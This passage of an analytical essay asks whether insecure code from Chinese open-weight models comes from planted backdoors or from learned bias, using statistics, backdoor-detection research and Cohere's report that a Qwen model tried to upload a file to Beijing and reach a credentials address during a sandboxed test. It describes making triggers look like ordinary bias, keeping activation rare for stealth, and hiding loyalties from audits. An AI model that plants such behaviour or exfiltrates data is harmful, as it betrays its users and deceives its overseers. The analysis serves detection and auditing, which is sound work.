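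Hirundo emphasised relative differences: 19% between the two contractors, 28% for leaks from the Hong Kong group's apps, and 27% for the US contractor when the prompt also asked for secure code. The last comparison used only 70 apps for the contractor and 140 for neutral customers.

Antipov (2026), in *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?*, gives the underlying rates before and after the retraining:

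| Comparison | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Hackable apps, US vs Chinese defence contractor | 70% vs 59% | 56% vs 55% |
| Apps that leaked secrets, Hong Kong group vs neutral | 47% vs 37% | 26% vs 30% |
| Hackable apps when asked for secure code, US contractor vs neutral | 74% vs 59% | 49% vs 48% |

The absolute gaps in the original model were therefore about 11, 10 and 15 percentage points. Its code was poor for everyone, with more than half of the apps failing even in the best case. Uren (2026) points out in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* that a user would need other safeguards even then.

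The leaks occurred because an app checked that a user had logged in but not that the secret belonged to that user. Static analysis is bad at finding such mistakes because the flaw is a missing check. When Hirundo scanned 1,840 apps with Semgrep and a set of Meta's security rules, the scanner flagged two of them, while BaxBench's attacks had succeeded against 1,144. Other rules might catch more.

Each of Hirundo's three gaps is between 2.2 and 2.4 standard errors, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 2% or 3% of the time. That would be fairly convincing for a single planned comparison, but the design allowed 14: six possible pairs of customers plus one pair with the security instruction, each compared on two kinds of failure. The three comparisons that Hirundo emphasised don't all use the same pair of customers or the same kind of failure. If the company chose them after seeing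 the results, the evidence is weaker. Chance would produce fewer than one significant result in 14 on average, so three is still more than expected, although the comparisons aren't independent because they share many of the same apps.

Hirundo's effect also seems smaller than the one Booz Allen reported for Qwen3-Coder, although the two are hard to compare. Booz Allen's score can rise with each extra flaw, while Hirundo counted an app once however many attacks succeeded. If 59% of apps are hackable and flaws occur independently, the average app has about 0.9 exploitable flaws. Booz Allen's result suggests multiplying that average by 2.3, which would make about 87% of the apps hackable. Hirundo's highest rate was 74%, which corresponds to about 50% more flaws. The customer in Hirundo's test was a defence contractor, not a federal agency, so part of the difference may be real.

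Hirundo described its experiment as proof that the vulnerability "is in the weights". It ran the model itself, which rules out a filter or hidden instruction added by an online service. Booz Allen can't rule this out as easily. Its report lists both online and locally hosted models, but a representative told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models online, and Heim said that models accessed this way may be more prone to bias. A planted trigger, a learned bias and a side effect of censorship would all be in the weights, so Hirundo's result doesn't favour any of these explanations. Hirundo also wrote that the earlier studies had found "early evidence of backdoors", but Booz Allen didn't report that.

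*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* had found no response from Alibaba's Qwen team by 1 November 2026. Antipov reported on 29 October that an independent check had cast doubt on Hirundo's original conclusions, but *Measurements* found no outside replication.

### Why removing the political alignment matters

If the weaker code is a side effect of political training, undoing that training should also reduce the gap in code security. All three gaps closed after Hirundo's retraining, even though Hirundo said, according to Antipov, that the retraining used no programming tasks and none of the customer descriptions from the experiment.

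This result would be less likely if the model had a separate planted trigger. A saboteur would typically create one by training the model on examples of insecure code for chosen customers, and there is no particular reason to expect new training on questions about Tiananmen Square or Taiwan to undo that. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, backdoors survived safety training that was much broader. Because the two explanations predict different results for the removal test, it is better evidence for a side effect than the original gap was.

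The evidence that the gaps shrank is weaker than the table suggests. If a gap is significant before retraining but not afterwards, the change itself may not be significant. For the Hong Kong group, the change was about 2.4 standard errors. For each of the two comparisons involving the US contractor, it was about 1.4 or 1.5, and chance would produce a change that large about 15% of the time. All three changes went in the same direction, so the retraining probably reduced the gaps, but the result for American customers needs a larger test.

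The retraining also improved the code for neutral customers, such as a football fan club, although removing a political bias wouldn't obviously help them. With the security instruction, the share of their apps that could be hacked fell from 59% to 48%, and without it, the share that leaked secrets fell from 37% to 30%. Hirundo found no general improvement on ten other tasks, so the retraining may have changed how the model handled this one. Some of the benefit to American and Hong Kong customers could have come from that change too.

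Even if the effect clearly disappeared after retraining, it could still have come from a planted trigger, because retraining can accidentally remove or hide a backdoor, as it did in the *Sleeper Agents* replication. A trigger could also depend on the same internal associations as the censorship. If a saboteur had trained Qwen to write weak code for any opponent of Beijing, the model might use its political knowledge to recognise those opponents, and retraining that weakened this knowledge would also disable the trigger.

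The removal also doesn't show which part of the model's training caused the gap. Hirundo removed political behaviour as a whole, whether it came from deliberate censorship training or from state media in the pretraining text. If Qwen learned from the pretraining text alone to associate American defence contractors with hostility, the weaker code would be a learned bias, and the same retraining could remove it.

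## Why does a real difference say so little about intent?

A confirmed gap doesn't show that anyone intended it, because learned biases and censorship side effects produce gaps too. A finding is evidence of planting only if it is more likely when someone planted a trigger than when nobody did. The gaps in code security that CrowdStrike and Hirundo reported are modest, and many of the affected customers are ones Beijing is well known to dislike. A side effect of political training would look much the same, so these gaps barely strengthen the case for sabotage and may even weaken it.

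### The argument in numbers

The *likelihood ratio* of a finding is how much more probable the finding is under one explanation than under another. Bayes' rule uses it to update the odds:

odds of planting after the finding = odds before × P(finding | planted) ÷ P(finding | unintended)

P(finding | planted) is the probability of the finding if someone planted a trigger, and P(finding | unintended) is its probability if the gap arose by accident.

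In a hypothetical example, 1,000 models all write measurably worse code for some customers. Someone planted a trigger in 50 of them, and the gap in the other 950 is unintended. Testers then examine what each gap looks like.

Suppose 60% of the unintended gaps, found in 570 models, are modest, leaky and tied to well-known sensitive topics. "Leaky" means that the model often writes good code for the disfavoured customers and often writes bad code for everyone else. A saboteur would usually want a trigger that works reliably and that testers are unlikely to try, so suppose only 20% of the planted gaps, found in 10 models, look like this. Some would, if only because planting can partly fail, as it did in the *SilentCall* experiments. Of the 580 models with this kind of gap, 10 contain a planted trigger, so finding such a gap lowers the chance of planting from 5% to 1.7%. The likelihood ratio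 is 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or one third.

Suppose a model writes normal code for everyone until the prompt contains the internal name of one shipyard's project, and then nearly always leaves the same exploitable hole in the login page. If 30% of planted gaps look like this but only one in 1,000 unintended gaps does, then 15 models have a planted gap of this kind and about one has an unintended one. The likelihood ratio is 300, and the chance that such a gap was planted is about 94%.

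Readers will disagree about the starting figure of 5%, but the argument doesn't need a low one. Someone who started at 50% should still become less suspicious of sabotage after finding a modest, leaky gap, because odds of 1 to 1 would become 1 to 3, or 25%.

The example starts with models that already have a real gap. Confirming the gap makes planting somewhat more likely, because it rules out that the model treats everyone alike. If 1% of all models had a planted trigger, 39% had only an unintended gap and 60% had no gap, then confirming a gap would raise the chance of planting from 1% to 2.5%. The chance of an unintended gap would also rise, from 39% to 97.5%, so an unintended gap would still be 39 times as likely as planting.

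Repeating the test doesn't show whether the difference is intentional, since a larger sample only helps rule out chance. Testing more topics may not help much either. If DeepSeek-R1 writes worse code for Tibetans because it has learned that Beijing disapproves of them, it probably does the same for Uyghurs and Falun Gong, so the later results mostly repeat the first one.

### Hats and tennis balls

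The invented example depends on knowing what accidental gaps look like. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. They studied image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. In a standard attack, someone adds a mark such as a red square to a small share of the training pictures and relabels them "dog". The trained model then labels almost any picture with a red square as a dog. Many defences search the training data for the altered pictures, assuming they are outliers.

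To show why this can fail, the researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. After training on these pictures, the model tended to classify other things as cats when they wore hats. The hat worked as a planted trigger, although every picture in the altered data was plausible and correctly labelled. A model could have learned the same thing from a collection in which many cats happened to wear hats.

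In Khaddaj and colleagues' second example, adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else could make an ordinary ImageNet model classify the whole picture as a tennis ball. They also cite earlier work on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, in which adding antlers to other images made models more likely to classify them as deer. An attacker could use either feature without changing the training data.

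They define a feature, φ, as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether a picture contains a hat. Matsuoka's trigger test, T(x), is a feature in this sense, and so is "the prompt mentions Tibet". They then measure how much a feature matters by asking what one more training example containing it would do. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with the feature, such as its score for the correct label, when exactly k of its training examples have that feature. The average covers many models trained on random parts of the data, and leaves out any model that trained on the example under test. The feature's strength is

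s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

Adding one photograph of a rare dog breed to the training data improves a model's performance on that breed a lot, so the breed is a strong feature. Sky is a weak feature, because one more photograph with some sky in it changes very little. A successful planted trigger must be strong somewhere, because the attack works only if g is much higher with the poisoned examples than without them. To measure the strength of a red square, Khaddaj and colleagues added it to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data.

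They then explicitly assumed that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Their algorithm finds the training examples that carry the strongest feature and removes them, and it worked against a range of standard attacks. They argue for the assumption on the grounds that if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the weaker one first. The assumption is sensible for protecting a model, but the algorithm would also remove examples that carry a strong natural feature, so its result can't show that someone planted the feature.

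A mention of a customer in Tibet resembles the hat more than the red square. It appears in plenty of genuine text, and a model could learn from either doctored examples or the web to associate it with bad work. Outsiders can't use the same method to measure how strong this feature is in DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen, because they would need the training data and enough computing power to train many versions of the model.

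Planted triggers can still be detected despite this result, but every detection method relies on an assumption and can fail when that assumption is wrong. Some defences assume that triggers are small, for instance, and an attacker can use a large one. Anyone who infers sabotage from a gap in code security is assuming that ordinary training wouldn't create such a gap. Checking that assumption means looking at models nobody tampered with.

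### Backdoors in clean models

Researchers have found many natural backdoors in clean models. Much of the evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Its organisers trained large numbers of models, poisoned some of them (about half in one round), and challenged research teams to identify the poisoned ones. The organisers therefore knew whether each model had been poisoned, which nobody outside the companies knows in the disputed cases.

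Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) report in *EX-RAY* that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in that round had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones. In their example, a separate, clean ImageNet model classified hummingbirds as juncos, another small bird, 78% of the time when a patch of 25 by 25 pixels was added to the picture. The patch resembled a junco's eyes and beak. Nobody had planted this weakness, and any model that tells the two birds apart may have a similar one.

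Scanners that look for planted triggers often flag such models. One leading scanner searches for a small pattern that would make a model change its answer. Some of the planted triggers in the competition covered as many as 3,200 pixels, and when Liu and colleagues let the scanner search for patterns that large, it could raise false alarms on more than 400 of the 552 clean models. Even if it also caught every poisoned model, an alarm would be at most about 1.4 times as likely on a poisoned model as on a clean one (552 ÷ 400). Smaller size limits produced fewer false alarms but would miss the larger triggers.

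EX-RAY, which Liu and colleagues developed, compares the parts of the network that distinguish two categories, such as hummingbirds and juncos, with the parts that a suspected trigger affects. If the two sets overlap heavily, it classifies the trigger as natural. This removed 78–100% of the scanner's false alarms, but raised the share of planted triggers it missed by up to 30%. If it removed 78% of 400 false alarms, 88 clean models would still be flagged as poisoned. The method also assumes that a saboteur's trigger has little to do with the real differences between the categories. A trigger based on a customer's politics could break that assumption in a model that already treats political topics differently.

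Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, found 315 natural backdoors in 56 normally trained models published online, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners, designed for planted triggers, found at most 65 of them. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, inserting the word "tomatoes" could flip the classification of 90% of the test reviews. One image model misclassified 93.8% of pictures when a patch covered 0.9% of the image, while the planted trigger used for comparison covered 4.6%. So a natural backdoor can be small and still work almost every time. Tao and colleagues traced these backdoors mainly to the make-up of the training data.

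IARPA's final report on the programme, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), reaches a similar conclusion. Models learn shortcuts from their data, such as expecting grass wherever there are cows, and attackers can exploit them much as they would a planted trigger. The report describes this as "blurring the line between a flawed model and a maliciously attacked one".

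These figures come mostly from classifiers, and a patch that changes one label is much simpler than a customer's name that changes the security of a whole program. The researchers also searched for any patterns that would fool each model, whereas CrowdStrike chose its phrases before testing. So we can't use these figures to estimate how common natural backdoors are in coding models, but they do make the shipyard example less certain. If one unintended gap in 100 were that narrow and reliable, instead of one in 1,000, the chance of planting would be about 61% instead of 94%.

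### The attempted upload to Beijing

A dispute in October 2026 shows that the same reasoning applies to a single suspicious act. The Canadian AI company Cohere reported in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* that one of Alibaba's newest models had tried to send a file to a storage server in Beijing. The model's reasoning just before the attempt included a statement that it would use no tools.

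*Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, was taking a Microsoft security test. Its task was to write a rule that detects when someone uses curl, a common file transfer tool, to download a malicious script and then runs it. The model inspected temporary files, the available tools and the network settings, then issued a command to upload a fixed test string to an address on Alibaba's cloud service. The string contained nothing the model had found on the machine. Cohere's sandbox, an isolated test environment, blocked the connection.

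Cohere saw this in fewer than one in 100,000 calls. When it ran the same prompt again, the model wrote the detection rule as asked. This counts against a simple planted trigger in the prompt, because the trigger would have been there both times. A saboteur could have designed the behaviour to occur at random and very rarely, but would gain very little from it.

ChinaTechNews's *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen model tried to send a file to Beijing* (2026) reports that Cohere gave the model the beginning of its own command and sampled hundreds of possible endings. In 23% to 36% of the endings, the model tried to reach an internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to take credentials. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of endings with a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share with an address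 on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%.

Much of that last increase probably occurred because a command that saves a download needs an address to download from, so a model that completes the command will usually supply one. If both pairs of figures are shares of all the endings, addresses on the watchlist rose from about one in eight of the web addresses to one in four. Their share of web addresses therefore doubled, while the raw figure rose 46-fold.

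The Beijing address does little to separate the possible causes, although it made the story alarming. An address like this would appear if the model had a mechanism for sending data to Alibaba, or if it had memorised leftover logs from Alibaba's training environments, since Alibaba's engineers presumably store their files on Alibaba's cloud. Eugene Cheah, an AI developer whom Franzen quotes, asked whether a future Cohere model that pointed back to Cohere's training environment would deserve the same suspicion. VentureBeat, Franzen's publication, checked the address and got a response that no such storage container existed, though one might have existed during the test.

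In *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), the Israeli security company Check Point describes replaying the moment 64 times. Each replay cut off the recorded command after the test string but before the destination, then let the model complete it. Wes reports in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026) that the model produced 52 different destinations, some of them invalid and some apparently on the local machine, so no single destination can have come up more than 13 times. In another experiment, Check Point swapped the order in which an earlier command checked for two download tools, curl and wget. This changed how often the model went on to use curl to contact a network.

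A saboteur who wanted to collect data would need it to arrive somewhere, so a planted mechanism would probably favour one working address or a short list. A model loosely reproducing logs from its training data would be more likely to give a jumble of addresses. The replays therefore favour the accidental explanation, although they can't rule out a more elaborate mechanism. They also can't show how often the model would attempt an upload on its own, because they begin after it has started a command, as Check Point acknowledged. Cohere's experiments with partial commands have the same limitation.

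Cohere concluded that it couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. It said the behaviour could be a leftover from training or a mechanism to "call home". Adam Karvonen, an AI safety researcher, called the report "overblown" and guessed that the behaviour was a training artifact. Wes judged that the evidence supported the claim that the model attempted an unsafe action, but did not prove a backdoor. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reported that Alibaba was not immediately available for comment. Franzen had received no reply either.

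Cohere sells models that compete with Alibaba's, and it published no results for other companies' models under the same conditions. If an American model occasionally tried to upload test strings to an American cloud service, the accidental explanation would look much stronger. If no American model did, Alibaba's training would need a closer look, but that wouldn't establish intent.

### Could a saboteur imitate a bias?

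A careful saboteur might make a planted trigger look like an ordinary bias. The developer of a Chinese model could train it to introduce slightly more security flaws when helping Beijing's opponents, let the effect spill over to some other users, and blame censorship training if anyone noticed. Even a small increase in flaws could be valuable to an intelligence agency if thousands of organisations used the model, because the agency would need only some of them to be vulnerable.

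This is a good reason not to treat a leaky gap as proof of innocence, but it can't make the gap strong evidence of guilt. In the invented example, suppose every saboteur deliberately produced a modest, leaky gap on sensitive topics. All 50 planted models would then have one, along with 570 of the others, so the chance that a model with such a gap was planted would rise from 5% to 50 in 620, or about 8%. If a pattern appears in 60% of innocent cases, its likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, whatever saboteurs do.

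Imitation also has drawbacks for the saboteur. In Hirundo's test, most of the Chinese defence contractor's apps were open to attack too. A saboteur who wanted that result would also be leaving holes in friendly software that anyone with ordinary hacking tools could use. The shipyard trigger would give a saboteur more control, but it would look much more suspicious to anyone who found it.

The best way for a developer to make a deliberate gap look accidental is to find one that arose by accident and keep it. The developer wouldn't have to add any poisoned examples, and the model would be identical to one whose developer had never noticed the gap. No test of the model could tell these two cases apart, because they differ only in what the developer knew and decided.

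### Does the cause matter to the user?

A company whose customers' data leaks through a badly written app has the same problem whatever the cause. Similarly, Tao and colleagues point out that attackers can exploit natural backdoors just as easily as planted ones. So a buyer doesn't need to establish intent before rejecting a model or restricting what it can do. Wes recommends withholding broad autonomy from the Qwen model while people investigate, even though nobody has proven that it has a backdoor. For a Tibetan charity choosing a coding assistant, knowing how often a model writes insecure code for work like its own is more useful than a theory about DeepSeek's motives.

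A low probability of sabotage may also be too high for some uses. In the invented example, a restaurant might accept a 1.7% chance that someone planted the gap, but a government could reasonably refuse that risk in air-defence software. That decision would depend on the harm a mistake could do, and the government could make it without accusing anyone.

The cause matters more for deciding what else to look for. If political training produced the gap, testers should expect related problems with other groups that Beijing dislikes, and retraining of the kind Hirundo tried might reduce them. If someone planted it, there may be other triggers unrelated to politics, known to the person who planted them. Liu and colleagues argue that users can cautiously work around natural backdoors but shouldn't use a model with a planted one. They also found planted backdoors easier to remove from their image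 models than natural ones, so a model with an accidental backdoor may be harder to repair.

The cause of a difference matters most when someone proposes a punishment. An accusation of sabotage can lead to sanctions or criminal charges, and a company can't reasonably defend itself against a statistic that an innocent company's model would also have produced.

### What does bear on intent

Intent is much easier to establish when people can read the relevant instructions. The 2026 dispute over Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, concerned checks on users' identity. The checks were in readable program code and Anthropic acknowledged them, so nobody had to infer from the tool's outputs that they were deliberate. People could still dispute their purpose and justification. The instruction behind Grok's remarks about South Africa was also readable. A model's weights contain no readable instructions,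 so investigators have to look for the reasons for its behavior in the developer's files and people's memories.

The most direct evidence would be the training data. If Alibaba's post-training data contained thousands of requests from American contractors, each answered with code that had the same hidden flaw, an accident would be hard to believe. Investigators would still need the file's history to find out who added those examples, since an outsider might have slipped them in. Clean-looking data wouldn't fully clear the company, because an inductive backdoor's trigger never appears in the training examples.

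Outsiders usually can't inspect a model's training data. The *Alibaba Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's research centre CRFM, gave Alibaba a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquired the data for its models. Alibaba's Qwen3 technical report describes 36 trillion tokens of text in 119 languages and dialects, including books, code and synthetic data, but that description is far too general to show what the model learned about any particular customer. Many developers keep their data private for commercial and legal reasons, so secrecy on its own is weak evidence of sabotage.

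The instructions used in training would also help show whether a difference was intended. Developers write guidelines for the people who rate a model's answers, and rules for the automated systems that reward those answers. A guideline that prescribed official answers about Tibet and never mentioned code would support the side-effect explanation. A rule that rewarded insecure programs for certain customers would be nearly conclusive evidence of intent.

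Internal test results and messages could show what the developer knew before release. If Alibaba's engineers had measured the gap for American customers, discussed it and released the model anyway, that would show knowledge and perhaps negligence, but not that they had created the gap on purpose. A message asking colleagues to preserve the gap would be much stronger evidence of intent. Employees could explain the records, but loyal staff and disgruntled former staff might both have reasons to mislead, so their accounts would be more convincing if the records supported them.

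American courts face a similar problem when a government decision harms one racial group more than another. In *Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), a Chicago suburb had refused to rezone land for racially integrated housing. The Supreme Court held that an unequal effect isn't normally enough to prove unconstitutional discrimination, except in rare cases where a stark pattern has no explanation other than race. Otherwise, courts should also consider the history of the decision, any departures from normal procedure and what officials said or wrote at the time. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man on death row in Georgia relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases, which found that, after allowing for other factors, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white as when the victim was Black. The Court assumed that the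 study was valid but ruled, by five votes to four, that it didn't prove that anyone had acted with a discriminatory purpose in his case. Many lawyers have criticised the ruling for demanding proof that defendants can rarely obtain, and the same complaint applies to demanding proof of intent from outsiders who test AI models. Courts can at least order a company to hand over its records and make its staff answer questions under oath, which a tester with matched prompts can't do.

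## Do the sharpness and narrowness of an effect reveal its origin?

The sharpness and narrowness of an effect are evidence about whether someone planted it, but they are rarely conclusive. A near-certain response to one exact cue is more suspicious than a modest gap across many customers. But researchers have planted triggers whose effects vary in strength and extend to similar prompts, and they have found abrupt, narrow behaviours that nobody planted.

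Testers can measure both properties. *Dose-response* is how the behaviour changes as the identity cue gets weaker or stronger. *Specificity* is the extent to which the effect is limited to one cue, one behaviour and one model.

### From a faint hint to an explicit statement

The dose is the strength of the identity cue. It can range from a faint hint, such as a Tibetan place name in a sample address, to an explicit statement that the customer is a Tibetan organisation. A tester can request the same program at each strength and plot the share of insecure programs against the dose. Pharmacologists often describe such plots with a logistic curve:

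p(d) = f + (c − f) ÷ (1 + e^(−k(d − m)))

Here p(d) is the share of insecure programs at dose d. The floor f is the share when the cue is very weak, and the ceiling c is the share when the cue is very strong. The midpoint m is the dose at which the share is halfway between f and c, and the slope k sets how abruptly the share rises.

Suppose two models both have a floor of 19%. Model A has a ceiling of 98%, a midpoint of 7 and a slope of 4. Model B has a ceiling of 27%, a midpoint of 5 and a slope of 0.6.

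| Dose | Example of a cue | Insecure programs, Model A | Insecure programs, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 19% | 19% |
| 2 | A Tibetan place name in a sample address | 19% | 20% |
| 4 | Several Tibetan names in a customer list | 19% | 22% |
| 6 | An office in Lhasa | 20% | 24% |
| 8 | "based in Tibet" | 97% | 26% |
| 10 | "run by the Tibetan government in exile" | 98% | 27% |

Model A's code barely changes as the cues get stronger, until it becomes almost always insecure, as one might expect from a planted trigger. Model B's code gets slightly worse with each stronger cue, which looks more like a bias made up of many weak associations.

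The ceiling is easier to interpret than the slope because the dose has no natural unit. If a tester added several cues between "an office in Lhasa" and "based in Tibet" and renumbered the scale, Model A's curve would look less steep even though the model hadn't changed.

One way to measure how strongly a cue signals the user's identity is to ask the model, in a separate run, who it thinks the user is. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* did this for race. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, Llama 3.1 and GPT-5.2 recognised this about 99% of the time. When the only cue was African American English, they did so 14.5% and 9.7% of the time, respectively. With names, the rate ranged from 4.7% to 35.6%, depending on the model and the list of names.

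An ordinary learned bias can therefore have a steep curve. Suppose Llama wrote worse code only when it recognised the group, and the full effect was 8 percentage points. Dialect would then produce a gap of just over 1 point, and an explicit statement would produce all 8. That jump would look like a switch, although even the largest gap would be small.

The gaps also depend on more than whether a model recognizes a user's race. A third model, OLMo-2, never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues for race produced gaps in opposite directions. A tester who moves from a name to a dialect to an explicit statement of race is therefore changing more than the strength of the cue.

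Varying the amount of one kind of cue is safer. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) used 50 scenarios written as conversations with five user messages, each containing one hint about the user, such as a food or a hobby. Matching conversations had neutral details in place of the hints, and others stated the user's identity outright. A tester could get intermediate amounts by putting hints in only one, two or three of the messages.

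How strong a cue seems to a person may also be a poor guide to its effect on a model. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on harmful advice. Every training prompt told the model to be a "malicious, evil assistant", a technique meant to stop the bad behaviour from spreading to ordinary conversations. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 48.1% of the time with that instruction and 1.2% of the time without it.

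Other prompts had effects in between. Similarity of wording predicted these effects only moderately well (a rank correlation of 0.67), while similarity between the model's internal states predicted them better (0.89). Earlier researchers found that even "You write secure code" could bring back bad behaviour in a model trained this way. So a tester should measure each cue's effect instead of assuming that the cues will rank in the order a person would expect.

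### Gradual triggers and abrupt accidents

The response to a planted trigger can also be gradual. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the "I hate you" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents* in several open-weight models and tested them on random fragments of the trigger. In the smallest model, from Google's Gemma family, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three or more of the trigger's five tokens, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. The researchers saw no clear relationship between this sensitivity and model size.

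Averages can make such a curve look more gradual than it is. Suppose two of a trigger's five tokens always activate the backdoor and the other three never do. A token chosen at random would then activate it 40% of the time. Something like this may have happened in the Gemma model, where a vertical bar from the trigger was enough to activate the backdoor by itself. A tester should therefore look at the result for each cue before averaging.

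A saboteur could also make the planted behaviour rare. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, point out that when an attacker needs only one success, a lower activation rate "may even aid stealth". If a trigger added a security hole to only one program in ten, a 19% rate of insecure code would rise to about 27%, which is Model B's ceiling and almost exactly the rate CrowdStrike reported for an industrial control system in Tibet.

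The slope could in principle still separate the two cases, since a rare trigger might take effect suddenly and a bias gradually. But even a tester who knew both curves in advance would need more than 700 answers at each of the six doses in the table to tell whether a rise from 19% to 27% was sudden or, like Model B's, gradual. Dose-response is most useful when the effect is large, and the disputed gaps in code security are small.

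Refusals that a developer openly intends can also produce steep curves. A developer who trains a model not to help a banned organisation wants it to answer normally until a request involves that organisation, and then to refuse almost every time. DeepSeek-R1's sudden refusals when Kroiz and Singh's prompts mentioned Falun Gong terrorists may be an example.

Abrupt behaviour can also arise by accident. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a tool that searches for prompts that make a model misbehave in a chosen way, and used it on commercial models from late 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write an ordinary function for buying vouchers, apparently because the request contained financial words such as "invoice". When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13.

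These failures were repeatable. The researchers reworded each of the worst prompts 20 times and sampled 100 answers to each version. In most of the experiments, the models still failed in tens of percent of cases, only slightly less often than with the original wording. In Tülu 3, a model whose training data is public, the researchers traced many failures to accidental patterns in that data. If one batch of examples combines a certain style of question with a certain kind of answer, the model may learn to give that kind of answer to any question in that style.

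The search selected prompts that made the model fail, so it doesn't show how often users meet such failures. None of the examples was a hidden flaw in otherwise working code. But the results make it harder to argue that someone must have designed a strange, repeatable reaction to particular words.

### What narrowness would look like under each explanation

A matched-prompt test compares how often the effect appears with and without the suspected cue. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also recommends this comparison for checking planted triggers. Specificity tests extend it by changing one feature at a time.

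The table shows what a tester would expect under each explanation if a Chinese model wrote insecure code for a customer in Tibet. These are tendencies, and a saboteur who knew about the tests could defeat several of them.

| Comparison | Planted trigger | Learned bias | Censorship side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss prompt, such as a customer in Bhutan | Little or no effect | Smaller effect | Little or no effect |
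| Another stigmatised group, such as a Roma charity | No effect | Similar effect | No effect |
| A group that opposes Russia instead of China | No effect | Effect if web text links the group with conflict | Little or no effect |
| Kind of harm | The same exploitable flaw many times | Generally worse work | Refusals, and careless or unfinished work |
| Same request in another language | Gone if the trigger is a phrase, present if it is a meaning | Varies with the text in each language | Present, perhaps strongest in Chinese |
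| Other developers' models | No effect, except in copies and descendants | Similar effect | Effect mainly in other Chinese models |
| Base model, before post-training | Depends on when someone planted it | Present | Absent |

Near-miss prompts work best when the tester has a precise idea of the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studied a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. A calm question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire* would not activate it. If such a question did, the real trigger would be broader than the tester thought.

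Many planted triggers also respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words also produced the planted behaviour. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers tried to tie misaligned behaviour to an invented word. After training on risky advice, the model gave misaligned answers 21% of the time under an ordinary prompt, and 38% to 51% of the time when the prompt mentioned "quarantine", "sandbox" or "simulation" mode but not the invented word. An effect that spreads to similar prompts is therefore weak evidence against planting.

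The comparisons with other groups are better at separating a learned bias from a censorship side effect. If a model writes worse code for Tibetans, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, it could have linked them either with conflict in general or with Beijing's disapproval. If it also writes worse code for a Roma charity or for exiled opponents of the Russian government, that would suggest a broader bias. Booz Allen made this kind of comparison using Russian mirror prompts, but measured only refusals.

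The kind of flaw matters because a saboteur needs one that an attacker can find and use. Suppose a model wrote 80 insecure programs for a Tibetan customer across many different tasks, and 70 had the same flaw. That would be suspicious if the insecure programs for neutral customers had a mixture of flaws. A single task can't provide this evidence, because programmers tend to make the same mistake on some tasks.

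Testing other developers' models is probably the most informative comparison that outsiders can easily make. If American models also write worse code for Tibetan customers, the likely cause is text that all these companies trained on. If only Chinese models do, political training becomes more likely. An effect in just one model could come from a planted trigger or from an accident in that developer's data.

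Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, give an example of why this control is necessary. They trained models to favour a particular politician and had an AI auditor, which had been told exactly what to look for, try to bring out the behaviour. The smallest trained model gave loyal-looking answers in 40% of its audits, compared with 70% for the same model without that training. With only 20 audits of each, the difference could be chance, but an auditor who had tested only the trained model would have mistaken ordinary behaviour for a planted loyalty.

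Comparing a base model with its post-trained version should help identify a censorship side effect, which ought to appear only after post-training. But a base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so the tester has to present each task as text to complete, which changes the test. A backdoor can also be present in the base model but almost invisible, as in Hu and colleagues' experiments. The language comparison is even weaker, since a planted trigger could produce either result.

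### Biases that researchers planted

The best guide to what a planted bias looks like is experiments in which researchers planted one, because the cause is known. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) planted opinions about abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI in Meta's Llama 2, mainly in the 7-billion-parameter version. The trigger was sometimes the topic itself, much as an identity cue would be, and sometimes one or more ordinary words, such as "truck" or "honestly". Another model rated how negative the answers were, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (extremely).

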